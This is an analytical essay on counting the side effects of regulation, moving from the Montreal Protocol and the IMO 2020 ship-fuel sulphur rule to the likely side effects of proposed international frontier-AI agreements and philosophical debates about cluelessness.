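The other part is that if particles are the main problem, a rule written for particles might reduce them more cheaply. Analysts can test this by including the direct rule among the options they compare. In 1987 governments had no climate treaty, so the CFC controls did not displace a cheaper climate policy. By 2016 they had climate treaties, but they still chose the ozone treaty for HFCs because it suited those gases better.

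The objection is weak against the original treaty, which passed on health benefits alone. It would apply to the Kigali Amendment if the members had defended HFC limits as ozone protection, but they openly said the aim was to protect the climate. When a side effect becomes the main reason for a measure, saying so seems the best response, because people can then judge the measure by its actual purpose.

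Anyone who counts co-benefits must also count harmful side effects in the same way:

net value = direct benefit + co-benefits − harmful side effects − costs of compliance

The main harm from the ozone treaty that analysts can price is the warming from HFCs. Velders and colleagues deducted 0.9 billion tonnes for it in 2010, which comes to $45 billion at the low carbon value and $171 billion at the high one. With WMO's later figure of about 0.5 billion tonnes, the harm falls to between $25 billion and $95 billion. Analysts cannot yet price the persistent acid that some newer refrigerants leave in water, because researchers do not know whether it will harm anyone. They can still list it, as EPA listed unknown hazards in 1988, and test how large the harm would have to be to change the conclusion.

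Extra benefits and extra harms are harder to treat equally in practice than in the formula. Supporters of a measure tend to look for the benefits and opponents for the harms, and either group can make a long list. A sensible rule is to include any effect large enough to matter to the decision and to ask for the same quality of evidence for benefits and harms.

### US rules and practice in late 2026

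The White House budget office has asked US agencies for roughly this since 2003. Under its Circular A-4, agencies should consider important side benefits and side harms and apply the same standards to both. The Biden administration replaced the 2003 version in 2023, and President Trump ordered its return in January 2025.

But other instructions largely override it for greenhouse gases. A January 2025 order disbanded the group that set the government's social cost of carbon and withdrew its figures. In May 2025 the budget office told agencies to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions only where a law plainly requires it. An agency that followed these instructions for the Montreal Protocol would probably put no money value on its climate benefit, although EPA put some value on it in 1988.

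The effect is clearest in the repeal of climate rules, where the lost benefits are a cost of repeal. In February 2026 EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and the endangerment finding, its formal conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. Officials said this would save Americans over $1.3 trillion. McDonald (2026), in *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’*, points out that the figure leaves out every benefit of the standards. By one of EPA's own calculations, ending the standards could cost the country billions.

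*Losing the Endangerment Finding*, from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, estimates a net cost of more than $700 billion over about 25 years for cars and other light vehicles. This differs from EPA's $1.3 trillion partly because EPA's figure is a gross saving across cars and trucks, while the institute's also counts what Americans lose. Only a net figure can show whether the repeal is worthwhile, though its size depends on forecasts of fuel prices and car sales as well as on the value of carbon.

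Other repeals have followed. On 1 October 2026 the congressional auditor, GAO, reported on a partial repeal of the carbon limits for power plants in *Environmental Protection Agency*. Later that month, according to Zycher's *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation* (2026), the administration announced it would rescind the 2024 limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production. The legal scholar Dan Farber argues in *Regulatory Blind Spots* (2026) that agencies are overlooking key benefits of the rules they roll back, and in *Phantom Deregulatory Savings* (2026) he calls EPA's claimed savings "a house of cards".

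## Side effects an international AI agreement could have

As of late 2026, no international agreement limits the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. There are some voluntary commitments, a new channel between the United States and China, and several proposals. Anyone estimating the side effects of an AI agreement is therefore in roughly the same position as an analyst of the ozone talks in 1986, with draft texts to read but no results to measure.

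Six side effects come up most often. The two that look largest are harmful. Medical advances would arrive later, and developers would put their effort into whatever the agreement didn't restrict. Lower emissions from data centres would be the closest counterpart to the Montreal Protocol's climate benefit, but this effect looks small. The size of nearly every effect depends on the kind of agreement, and sometimes so does whether it is helpful or harmful.

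### What exists and what people have proposed

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). The companies accepted safety standards that include independent audits and safeguards to keep AI systems out of computers they should not access, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

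A few days earlier, at a summit in Washington, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither agreed to limit anything. Both governments published nearly the same wording, which ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, outlines a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports, and he rejects a general pause.

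The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, believes that AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone, and it wants a pause. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common AI chip, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. A second published draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, uses the same kind of limit.

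| Design | Main terms | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Companies monitor themselves and hire auditors | Signed, voluntary |
| US–China dialogue | Talks and an incident channel | Agreed, no limits |
| Pacing law (Amodei) | Testing, inside evaluators, waiting periods | Proposed |
| Halt (Scher and colleagues) | Training limits, research bans, chip tracking | Draft text |

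### Medical and scientific benefits that arrive late

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei sells frontier models, so he has a reason to think highly of them. But Scher and colleagues, who want to stop frontier development, also list forgone benefits first among the drawbacks of their plan.

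The cost of a delay is easy to write down and very hard to fill in:

lives lost = deaths a year × share that frontier AI would prevent × years of delay

Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If frontier AI led to treatments that prevented one in ten of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about a million more deaths. The one in ten is a guess, and nobody has good evidence for a better number. The length of the delay would depend largely on the agreement itself. On these assumptions, a single 90-day wait would mean about 250,000 more deaths, and a twenty-year halt would mean 20 million. The 20 million is an upper limit, since researchers would find some of the same treatments without frontier AI during those twenty years.

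A limit on frontier training would still allow much of medical AI. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, and they explicitly exempt safe AI with a specific purpose, such as self-driving cars. Many scientific tools are also small. Training AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its makers a share of a Nobel Prize, took only a few thousandths of the 10²⁴ operations at which the ban begins. But the largest version of ESM3, a 2024 model for designing proteins, took slightly more than 10²⁴. It would have needed an exception, and the next generation of such tools will probably be bigger, so the wording of the exceptions would matter a lot to biologists.

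Medicine also has bottlenecks that AI does not remove, such as the years of patient trials a new drug has to go through. If laboratories already have more promising drugs than hospitals can test, a delay in finding more does little harm until the queue shortens. This is a reason to think the formula overstates the harm from a short delay, but a much weaker reason to think it does so for a long one.

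This side effect is therefore harmful under any agreement that slows frontier models, but its size varies. It is close to zero under the White House accord. Under a pacing law it is a delay of months, which could add up over several generations of models. Under a halt it could be the largest side effect.

### Effort that moves to better algorithms or other countries

When governments restricted CFCs, part of the demand moved to HFCs, which the ozone treaty did not yet cover. A limit on computing power would similarly leave developers free to improve a model by training it more efficiently.

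They are already doing so quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall to a third each year. Suppose that a frontier model takes 10²⁶ operations today:

operations needed after t years = 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ

After a little over four years, a treaty that only capped training at 10²⁴ FLOP would permit models as capable as the ones it was meant to prevent, because the computation needed to train them would have fallen to that level.

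In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He thinks that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, though he still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish warned that rules which start at 10²⁶ operations can miss strong models, and said that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

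On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying computing power. One commenter agreed that secret projects now look easier, so a pause could not last as long. Vladimir Nesov was less alarmed, guessing that one of Anthropic's strongest models had taken about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that the newest techniques would reduce this to about 10²⁶, which is still an enormous amount of computing to hide.

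The news that frontier models take 10²⁶ operations rather than 10²⁷ is worst for laws with a threshold of 10²⁶. For the MIRI draft, whose limit of 10²⁴ is a hundred times lower, it mainly shortens the time the limit would last. At the same rate of progress, the limit would hold for four years instead of a little over six.

#### Why the draft also bans research

Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could run unmonitored, perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at half their maximum speed. They would need four years to reach 10²⁴ operations and four hundred years to reach 10²⁶. This margin is comfortable only if algorithms don't improve. After four more years of algorithmic progress at the historical rate, the same chips could train a model as capable as a current frontier model in four years.

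Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research into better training methods as well, though they say they dislike having to. They worry that a ban confined to machine learning could shift the effort again, by encouraging researchers to invent other kinds of AI outside the legal definition. So they define AI very broadly, and concede that their definition may be too broad.

Displacement may be smaller than the formula suggests, because some improvements help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a technique saves 10 per cent at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. The paper is about AI that speeds up its own development, not treaties, but the point applies to both. Developers under a strict cap would gain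 little from such techniques and would have trouble discovering them. Part of the threefold yearly gain probably depended on training runs getting bigger, and a cap would stop that growth.

#### What chip export controls show

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and these restrictions are the nearest thing to a trial of limits on computing power. People often cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that scarcity makes developers more efficient. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the American rules, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

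The same comparison puts OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴, close to DeepSeek's figure, although OpenAI faced no export controls. Efficiency saves money whether or not chips are scarce, so this is weak evidence that the controls caused DeepSeek's work on efficiency, though they may have added to it.

The evidence that work moves elsewhere is better. For years Chinese companies could use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without wider enforcement, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps two years. These are rough figures from 2025, but they show why the number of members matters much more for AI than it did for ozone in 1987, when a country outside the treaty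 could add to the damage but not undo what the members had achieved.

A limit on results instead of inputs would close part of the gap. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A more efficient method lowers the loss, so efficiency gains would count against the limit. But Kaplan points out that this loss does not depend on the second stage, in which developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to write code or solve science problems. A developer close to the limit would have a strong reason to put more work into that stage.

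### Power and intrusive monitoring

The MIRI draft would give a few institutions great power. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council. A technical body would keep a list of approved training methods and supervise every permitted training run above 10²² operations. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips, inspectors would have continuing access to data centres, and governments would interview researchers to check that they were not working on forbidden topics.

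The monitoring would directly affect fewer people than the description suggests. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individuals own that many, and Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the banned research. For those people, though, the monitoring would be far more intrusive than anything in the ozone treaty, under which governments report quantities of chemicals and don't need to track what individual chemists are working on.

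Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but they argue that having no agreement would be worse because one to ten people might then end up controlling a superintelligence. Their argument assumes that someone will soon build such a system and that its makers will be able to control it. Readers who accept both assumptions may well conclude that the agreement spreads power out, but those who doubt either should count the monitoring as a drawback.

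The worry with a pacing law is that it could favor the companies already ahead, since rules that slow everyone equally tend to keep the leaders in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. McCandlish, however, expects the lower threshold of 10²⁵ to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes that it trains more efficiently than they do and so has more models between the two thresholds.

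A halt could protect incumbents even more than pacing would, though its supporters rarely discuss this. Companies could keep selling models they had trained with 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations before the agreement began, while newcomers could not legally train a model with more than 10²⁴. The draft would also limit further training of old models to 10²³ operations, which would restrict incumbents but would not let anyone catch up with them.

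No study measures any of this. The effect is probably harmful under a pacing law and could go either way under a halt.

### Electricity and emissions

AI accounts for much of the growth in data centres' electricity use. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to *Governing the unprecedented climate lessons to AI safety*. At 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, a little below the recent world average, generating that much electricity would emit about 0.38 billion tonnes a year.

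Very little of it comes from the large training runs that an agreement would ban. Suppose that a company trains a model with 10²⁶ operations on H100s at half their maximum speed, and that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts once servers and cooling are included:

10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.5) ≈ 2 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or 56 million chip-hours

56 million hours × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 0.08 terawatt-hours

That is about one 12,000th of the forecast for 2030. A hundred such runs a year would account for less than 1 per cent. Most of the rest goes to running models for users, smaller experiments and ordinary computing. Neither Amodei's law nor the MIRI draft would stop people using the models they already have.

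An agreement could reduce emissions much more if it discouraged companies from building data centres, which they build partly in the hope of training and selling better models. If that cut data centres' electricity use by a fifth in 2030, it would avoid about 0.08 billion tonnes of emissions. Velders and colleagues' estimate of what the ozone treaty avoided in 2010 is over a hundred times as large, and more cautious estimates are about 35 to 50 times as large.

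It is also uncertain whether an AI agreement would raise or lower emissions. More efficient algorithms would reduce the electricity needed for each task, but people run more tasks when each one costs less. Better AI could help engineers cut emissions, or help oil companies find more oil. Resources' *Four lessons from energy and climate policy for governing artificial intelligence* reports that energy executives at their industry's main annual conference asked both how to meet AI's power demand and how AI could unlock new energy resources.

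So far politics has pushed in the other direction. At the meeting where companies signed the White House accord, Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres despite local opposition.

### Theft and misuse

Whether better security counts as a side effect depends on what the agreement is for. The companies that signed the White House accord promised audits and protections, so security is part of that accord's direct benefit. The MIRI draft is meant to prevent a superintelligence that nobody can control, so less cybercrime or a lower risk of engineered diseases would be a co-benefit. Scher and colleagues hope such co-benefits will win over people who do not share their main fear.

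Slower development leaves time for protective work. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. One company's promise is weak evidence, but it is an example of slowing development to make time for this work. Slower development would also give defenders outside the AI companies more time. Scher and colleagues expect a period when AI can attack power grids and hospitals but nobody has yet used AI to secure them. Halting development before then would avoid this period.

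Amodei argues, by contrast, that the same systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI. Withholding stronger models from everyone would also deprive defenders of them, which matters more if some attackers are outside the agreement.

Scher and colleagues warn that verification could leak sensitive information, and under their plan inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. But the plan would also gather the world's AI chips into a limited number of known buildings, which are easier to guard than thousands of scattered ones.

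A badly chosen threshold can also leave dangerous systems without any safeguards. McCandlish said that an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, fell outside the scope of regulation because of reliance on the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The net effect is probably beneficial under most designs, but there are no figures for its size.

### Trust between governments

An agreement could make the United States and China trust each other more, or give them something new to accuse each other of. The only recent evidence is the September summit, and it is weak. ChinaTechNews's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) describes a meeting with few breakthroughs, but both sides said afterward that tensions had eased. The governments also discussed trade and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new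 AI safety* (2026). Since AI was one item among many, it would be wrong to credit the AI channel with any easing of tensions, which may instead have led to the channel.

A verified halt would test relations much harder. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume the other is hiding chips, so they want to locate every existing chip instead of relying on voluntary declarations. Successful inspections could build confidence over the years, but a failed one could be dangerous because the draft lets members go beyond sanctions and disrupt a project they believe is heading for superintelligence. The ozone treaty never needed such a clause. When scientists traced illegal CFC-11 to eastern China, the Chinese government remedied the problem by improving enforcement.

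Amodei proposes both cooperating with China on safety and using export controls to hold China back. Governments have managed such combinations before, but the controls give Chinese officials a reason to suspect that the safety talks are also meant to hold China back.

Assumptions about China can also be wrong. *Notes from the other existential risk* notes that many climate campaigners long saw China as an obstacle, yet it now makes over 80 per cent of the world's solar panels. The essay says a similar argument about China persists in AI debates. The solar example is a reason to be cautious about pessimistic forecasts, though China profits from exporting solar panels and would not profit in the same way from restraint on AI.

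### The Montreal Protocol as a model for AI

Supporters of limits on AI often cite the Montreal Protocol, mostly to show that governments can agree to restrict a profitable technology. Some also want to copy its measurable limits and, above all, its trade restrictions on countries that don't join.

The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) applies the treaty's lessons in detail to a field close to AI. It credits the treaty's success to binding and achievable targets, regular reporting, money for poorer countries and penalties for reluctant ones. It also mentions that, by one count, only about fifteen companies made the chemicals the treaty restricted. Even fewer companies make frontier AI, which is perhaps the best argument for comparing an AI agreement to the Montreal Protocol.

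In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas propose a related design, a framework convention on AI that would include some specific obligations from the start. A framework convention is a broad treaty to which governments add detailed rules later. The Vienna Convention was one for ozone, but it left the specific obligations to the Montreal Protocol.

People who doubt the comparison with the Montreal Protocol usually argue first that frontier AI has no substitute. Industry could replace the banned gases because refrigerator owners did not care which gas kept their food cold, but a halt on frontier AI would withhold the capability that buyers want. Measurement is also harder, since scientists can find a banned gas in an air sample from another continent, but no instrument can detect a training run that way.

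A more serious difference for an agreement like MIRI's is that the ozone treaty could tolerate cheating and leaks. Even tens of thousands of tonnes of illegal CFC-11 delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligence built in breach of their agreement could end human life. Their draft takes its preamble from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they made its main commitment stricter than that treaty's because of this danger. If they are right about the danger, it would not be safe to copy the ozone treaty's forgiving, gradual approach. That approach better suits a pacing law, where missing a target increases the risk for a while and governments can tighten the rules later.

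Side effects are almost absent from this debate. The Stimson Center mentions that the move to HFCs inadvertently added to global warming, but as an example of how the treaty adapted to new science. *Governing the unprecedented climate lessons to AI safety* treats AI's carbon footprint as important but criticizes other comparisons of AI and climate for straying into that topic. Without drawing on the ozone case, Scher and colleagues give the fullest list of unwanted effects, which covers lost benefits, authoritarian abuse, leaked secrets, costs to industry and the loss of America's lead.

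## Valuing an AI agreement whose side effects could help or harm

The Montreal Protocol's climate benefit is no reason to expect good side effects from an AI agreement. In 2020, a global limit on a pollutant in ship fuel had a climate side effect of roughly the same size in the opposite direction. Analysts can do better by listing the side effects they can think of and working out how large each would have to be to change the decision. They should also put a value on terms that let members correct mistakes, though members can misuse those terms.

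### The formula, with an invented example

An agreement is worth its direct benefit plus its side effects, minus its costs. Nobody knows these amounts in advance, so an analyst multiplies each possible outcome by its probability:

expected value = p × B + Σ (pᵢ × sᵢ) − C

B is the benefit if the agreement achieves its purpose, and p is the chance that it does. Each sᵢ is a possible side effect, positive if it helps and negative if it harms, and pᵢ is its probability. C is the expected cost of complying with the agreement and enforcing it.

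Every term is measured relative to the world without the agreement. If data centres would have become more efficient anyway, the electricity they save counts as zero. Each effect should also be counted only once, which is harder to ensure for AI than it was for ozone. HFCs warmed the climate but did not deplete the ozone layer, so their warming was clearly a side effect. Developers who respond to a computing limit by finding better algorithms might build the systems that the members wanted to prevent. That lowers p, so an analyst who also subtracts it as a side effect counts it twice.

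Take an invented agreement, measured in arbitrary units. Its direct benefit is 100, after allowing for the chance of failure, and it costs 30. It has one side effect, which is equally likely to be a gain of 60 or a loss of 60:

100 − 30 + (0.5 × 60) − (0.5 × 60) = 70

The possible side effects average to zero, but only one of them will happen, so the agreement will turn out to be worth either 130 or 10.

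### Leaving unknown effects out, or adding a bonus

The example assumes that the analyst knows the size and the odds of the side effect. Often nobody does, and the simplest response is to leave the side effect out of the valuation. That is reasonable when nothing suggests whether it would help or harm. But in 1988 EPA had identified both avoided warming and hazards from replacement chemicals, so it made a poor choice when it largely left them out.

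A more optimistic response is to raise the AI agreement's value from 70 to 80 or 90. The reasoning is that the ozone treaty did a lot of good that nobody had planned, so an AI agreement probably will too.

The Montreal Protocol helped the climate because CFCs happen to trap heat. An AI agreement would restrict chips and training runs instead, and the closest similar benefit, lower electricity use, looks small.

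The bonus also depends on a single case that people remember because it went well. If a hundred treaties had large unplanned side effects, supporters of the next treaty could cite a good example whether fifty of those effects were good or only five. One famous success is therefore very weak evidence of how common good side effects are.

Social scientists call this mistake sampling on the dependent variable. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, 2015) illustrates it with entrepreneurs. Someone who studies only successful entrepreneurs may find that nearly all are optimists, but most of those who failed may have been optimists too.

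### The limit on sulphur in ship fuel

On 1 January 2020 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, lowered the sulphur limit for ship fuel from 3.5 to 0.5 per cent. The aim was to protect health, because burning sulphur produces sulphur dioxide, which turns into fine sulphate particles that are dangerous to breathe. The rule cut ships' sulphur dioxide emissions by about 80 per cent, or 8 million tonnes a year (Smith, Henry and colleagues, 2026, *Recent Modelling Studies Systematically Underestimate the Warming from IMO2020 Shipping Regulations*).

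The same particles cool the planet. They reflect some sunlight directly, but their larger effect is through clouds, because cloud droplets form around particles. With more particles, the same amount of water forms more, smaller droplets, which together reflect more sunlight. Smaller droplets also turn into rain more slowly, so the cloud may last longer, although faster evaporation can offset part of this. Ships have an unusually strong effect because they release particles into clean air over dark ocean.

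The brighter clouds appear in satellite images as lines along shipping routes, known as ship tracks. Yuan, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Global Reduction in Ship-tracks from Sulfur Regulations for Shipping Fuel*, trained a deep learning model to find these tracks and reported that they were rarer in 2020 than at any time in recent decades. The pandemic contributed to the drop. The researchers estimated that the fuel rule itself added a forcing of 0.02 to 0.22 watts per square metre.

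#### Estimates before and after the rule

Scientists had predicted the effect. Lauer and colleagues (2009) simulated a global limit of 0.5 per cent, the same limit that took effect eleven years later. Partanen and colleagues (2013) and Sofiev and colleagues (2018) also published estimates in time for governments to read them.

Most later estimates are near the lower end of that earlier range. Jordan and Henry ran a British climate model in *IMO2020 Regulations Accelerate Global Warming by up to 3 Years in UKESM1*, and Gettelman, Christensen and colleagues reached a similar figure in *Has Reducing Ship Emissions Brought Forward Global Warming?* (2024). The exception is a much higher estimate that James Hansen and his colleagues published in 2025.

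| Estimate | Forcing added by the rule (watts per square metre) |
|---|---|
| Lauer and colleagues | 0.30–0.31 |
| Partanen and colleagues | 0.33 |
| Sofiev and colleagues | 0.07 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 0.02–0.22 |
| Jordan and Henry | 0.14 |
| Gettelman and colleagues | 0.12 |
| Hansen and colleagues | 0.5 |
| Smith and colleagues | 0.10–0.41 |

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from how researchers report the numbers. A second study by Yuan and colleagues, in 2024, became known for a forcing of 0.2. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that this was an average over the oceans only. Oceans cover about 71 per cent of the Earth, so the global figure is 0.14.

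In *How human-caused aerosols are ‘masking’ global warming*, Hausfather (2025) converted eight recent forcing estimates into temperature by running each through a simple climate model 841 times, and weighted the estimates equally. He estimated that the rule had warmed the world by about 0.04°C by 2025, with a range of 0.02 to 0.16°C, and that the central figure rises to 0.05°C by 2030. The top of the range is high mainly because he included Hansen's estimate.

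An effect this small is hard to see in measured temperatures. *Surface temperature effects of recent reductions in shipping SO2 emissions* (Watson-Parris, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) concludes that it is within the climate's natural variability, though Gettelman and colleagues did find a weak, partial match between the pattern of recent cloud changes and the pattern in their simulations.

#### The dispute over particle size

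Smith and colleagues argue that recent models agree on about 0.1 watts per square metre because they share mistaken assumptions. Climate models cannot simulate an individual exhaust plume, so modellers must assume how much of the sulphur leaves the ship as ready-made particles and how large those particles are. The British model puts half of the particle mass into particles 150 nanometres across and half into particles ten times as wide. Most particles measured in real exhaust are smaller than 90 nanometres.

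Size matters because a given mass makes many more small particles than large ones. The number grows with the inverse cube of the diameter, and the widest particles are so few that they hardly count. Moving the whole mass to particles of 60 nanometres therefore multiplies their number by:

2 × (150 ÷ 60)³ ≈ 31

The 2 appears because only half of the mass started in the 150-nanometre group. With more particles to seed droplets, the clouds brighten more, so removing the sulphur has a larger effect. When Smith and colleagues changed only the size, the forcing rose from 0.10 to between 0.19 and 0.31. Raising the share of sulphur emitted as particles from 2.5 to 10 per cent brought it to 0.41. If warming rises in proportion, it would be roughly 0.15°C by 2030 instead of Hausfather's 0.05°C.

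They also compared their results with a satellite study of three cloudy ocean regions. The standard model gave a cloud effect between 4 and 40 times too small. The version with the highest forcing still underestimated the effect by a factor of about two.

In the published reviews of the paper, three referees disagreed about how much this proves. Two thought the conclusions were overstated, one of them because they rest on a single model. The third, Robert Wood of the University of Washington, thought the paper was almost ready to publish and its result potentially very important. But he doubted that the result would hold if the model spread plumes at their real speed, about 2 kilometres an hour, instead of diluting them across a huge grid box at once. He also pointed to observations of less water in clouds along a shipping lane, the opposite of what the model produces.

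A figure above 0.1 is fairly well supported, because the measurements of exhaust are direct and the older models that used small particles gave similar results. Support for 0.4 is much weaker, and Hansen's 0.5 has the least. One scientist who commented on it for the Science Media Centre (2025) said other assessments of the shipping effect on 2023's record temperatures ranged from negligible to small. Smith and colleagues note that critics think Hansen's figure may include changes in clouds caused by warmer seas.

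#### What the case does to the bonus

The ozone treaty had probably avoided a net forcing of 0.1 to 0.2 watts per square metre by 2010. The fuel rule added about as much within months. Both were global environmental rules for a single industry, and both affected the climate through the physical properties of the substance they removed. An analyst who credited the fuel rule with a climate benefit in 2018 because of Montreal would have got the direction wrong. Estimates already published at the time gave a harmful forcing of 0.07 to 0.33 watts per square metre, a range that still covers most of today's figures.

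The fuel rule may well have been worth it. Hausfather notes that outdoor air pollution contributes to millions of early deaths a year, and the particles were only hiding warming from greenhouse gases already in the air. Jordan and Henry describe the harm as global warming arriving up to three years earlier. But the rule's supporters still had to weigh that harm.

### Hirschman's hiding hand

Two cases with opposite results cannot show which result is more common. The economist Albert Hirschman offered a general reason for optimism in *Development Projects Observed* (1967), a study of eleven large projects in poorer countries. He argued that planners underestimate both a project's difficulties and their own ability to solve them. In his account, a "hiding hand" conceals difficulties that would have stopped them from starting, so they begin, get into trouble and find solutions that often make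 the project more valuable than anyone had expected.

For an AI agreement, this would suggest signing even if the known difficulties look discouraging, because governments and companies would find ways round them. One real example of the pattern is a light-rail line from Karlsruhe to Bretten in Germany, which cost 78 per cent more than planned but was used 158 per cent more than forecast.

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein tested how typical such cases are with data on 2,062 infrastructure projects in 104 countries. On average, costs were 39 per cent higher than estimated and benefits were 10 per cent lower. They had figures for both costs and benefits on 327 projects, and benefits exceeded the forecast by more than costs did in only 22 per cent of these. Flyvbjerg later replied to critics in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018), agreeing that Hirschman's hiding hand exists but maintaining that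 it is not typical.

If the invented AI agreement performed as these projects did on average, its benefit would fall from 100 to 90 and its cost would rise from 30 to about 42. Its value would then be about 48 instead of 70, before counting any side effect. An analyst adjusting for past experience therefore has more reason to lower the estimate than to raise it.

The adjustment is rough, however. The study measured benefits by a project's first-year use, such as the number of passengers on a railway, and did not cover effects on unrelated problems. Treaties also resemble regulations more than railways, and Flyvbjerg and Sunstein report that existing studies of American rules, though small, find errors in both directions and no systematic bias. Companies sometimes find cheaper ways to comply than expected, as many did when they gave up CFCs. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's data are good evidence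 against a general bonus, but weak evidence that an AI agreement's side effects would be harmful.

### When unknown effects cancel and when they do not

If neither a bonus nor a penalty is justified, the unknown effects might seem to cancel out. Philosophers have examined this idea closely because it poses a problem for any view on which consequences matter.

James Lenman raised the problem in 2000. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as his paper, sets out the argument. People have no idea what the long-term results of their actions will be, so they have no idea what reasons for acting those results give them. An ethical theory has to be able to guide people, so consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, is not an adequate theory. The usual reply, as *The Cluelessness Objection* on utilitarianism.net explains, is that people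 should act on expected value, and that results nobody can foresee do not change it.

Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepts this reply for some cases and rejects it for others. Her example of a case where it works is helping an old lady across the road. The delay slightly changes the movements of everyone nearby, which changes which children they conceive, and those children go on to affect the world for centuries. These effects do not fade away. Nor do they literally cancel. If each of n independent effects is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the average size of their total is about:

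0.8 × √n

With 10,000 effects that is about 80, far more than the one small benefit of getting across the road.

The effects cancel in the expected value because the evidence is symmetrical. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a dictator, but so might walking past her, and no one has any reason to think either is more likely. If we give both the same probability, their contributions add up to zero.

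Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities when the evidence favours none of them. The rule can give contradictory probabilities. If someone is about to take a book of unknown colour from a shelf, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" makes the chance of red one half, but listing ten colours makes it one tenth. Greaves replies that such contradictions only rule out applying the principle to every case. Doctors and scientists rely on similar reasoning whenever they start a trial without favouring any result. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) goes further, arguing that nobody can prove the principle but that any practical reasoning would be impossible without it.

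Greaves thinks the appeal to symmetry fails when there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, charities that give out bed nets save children from malaria, which also affects the size of the population. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments rest on different evidence, so they are not symmetric, and being unable to settle the question does not make the odds even. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* replies that Greaves's distinction between these cases and symmetric ones breaks down, and that the problem is worse than she believes. The distinction is still useful for valuing a treaty. If someone can name the mechanism behind an effect, the valuation should not leave that effect out on the grounds of symmetry.

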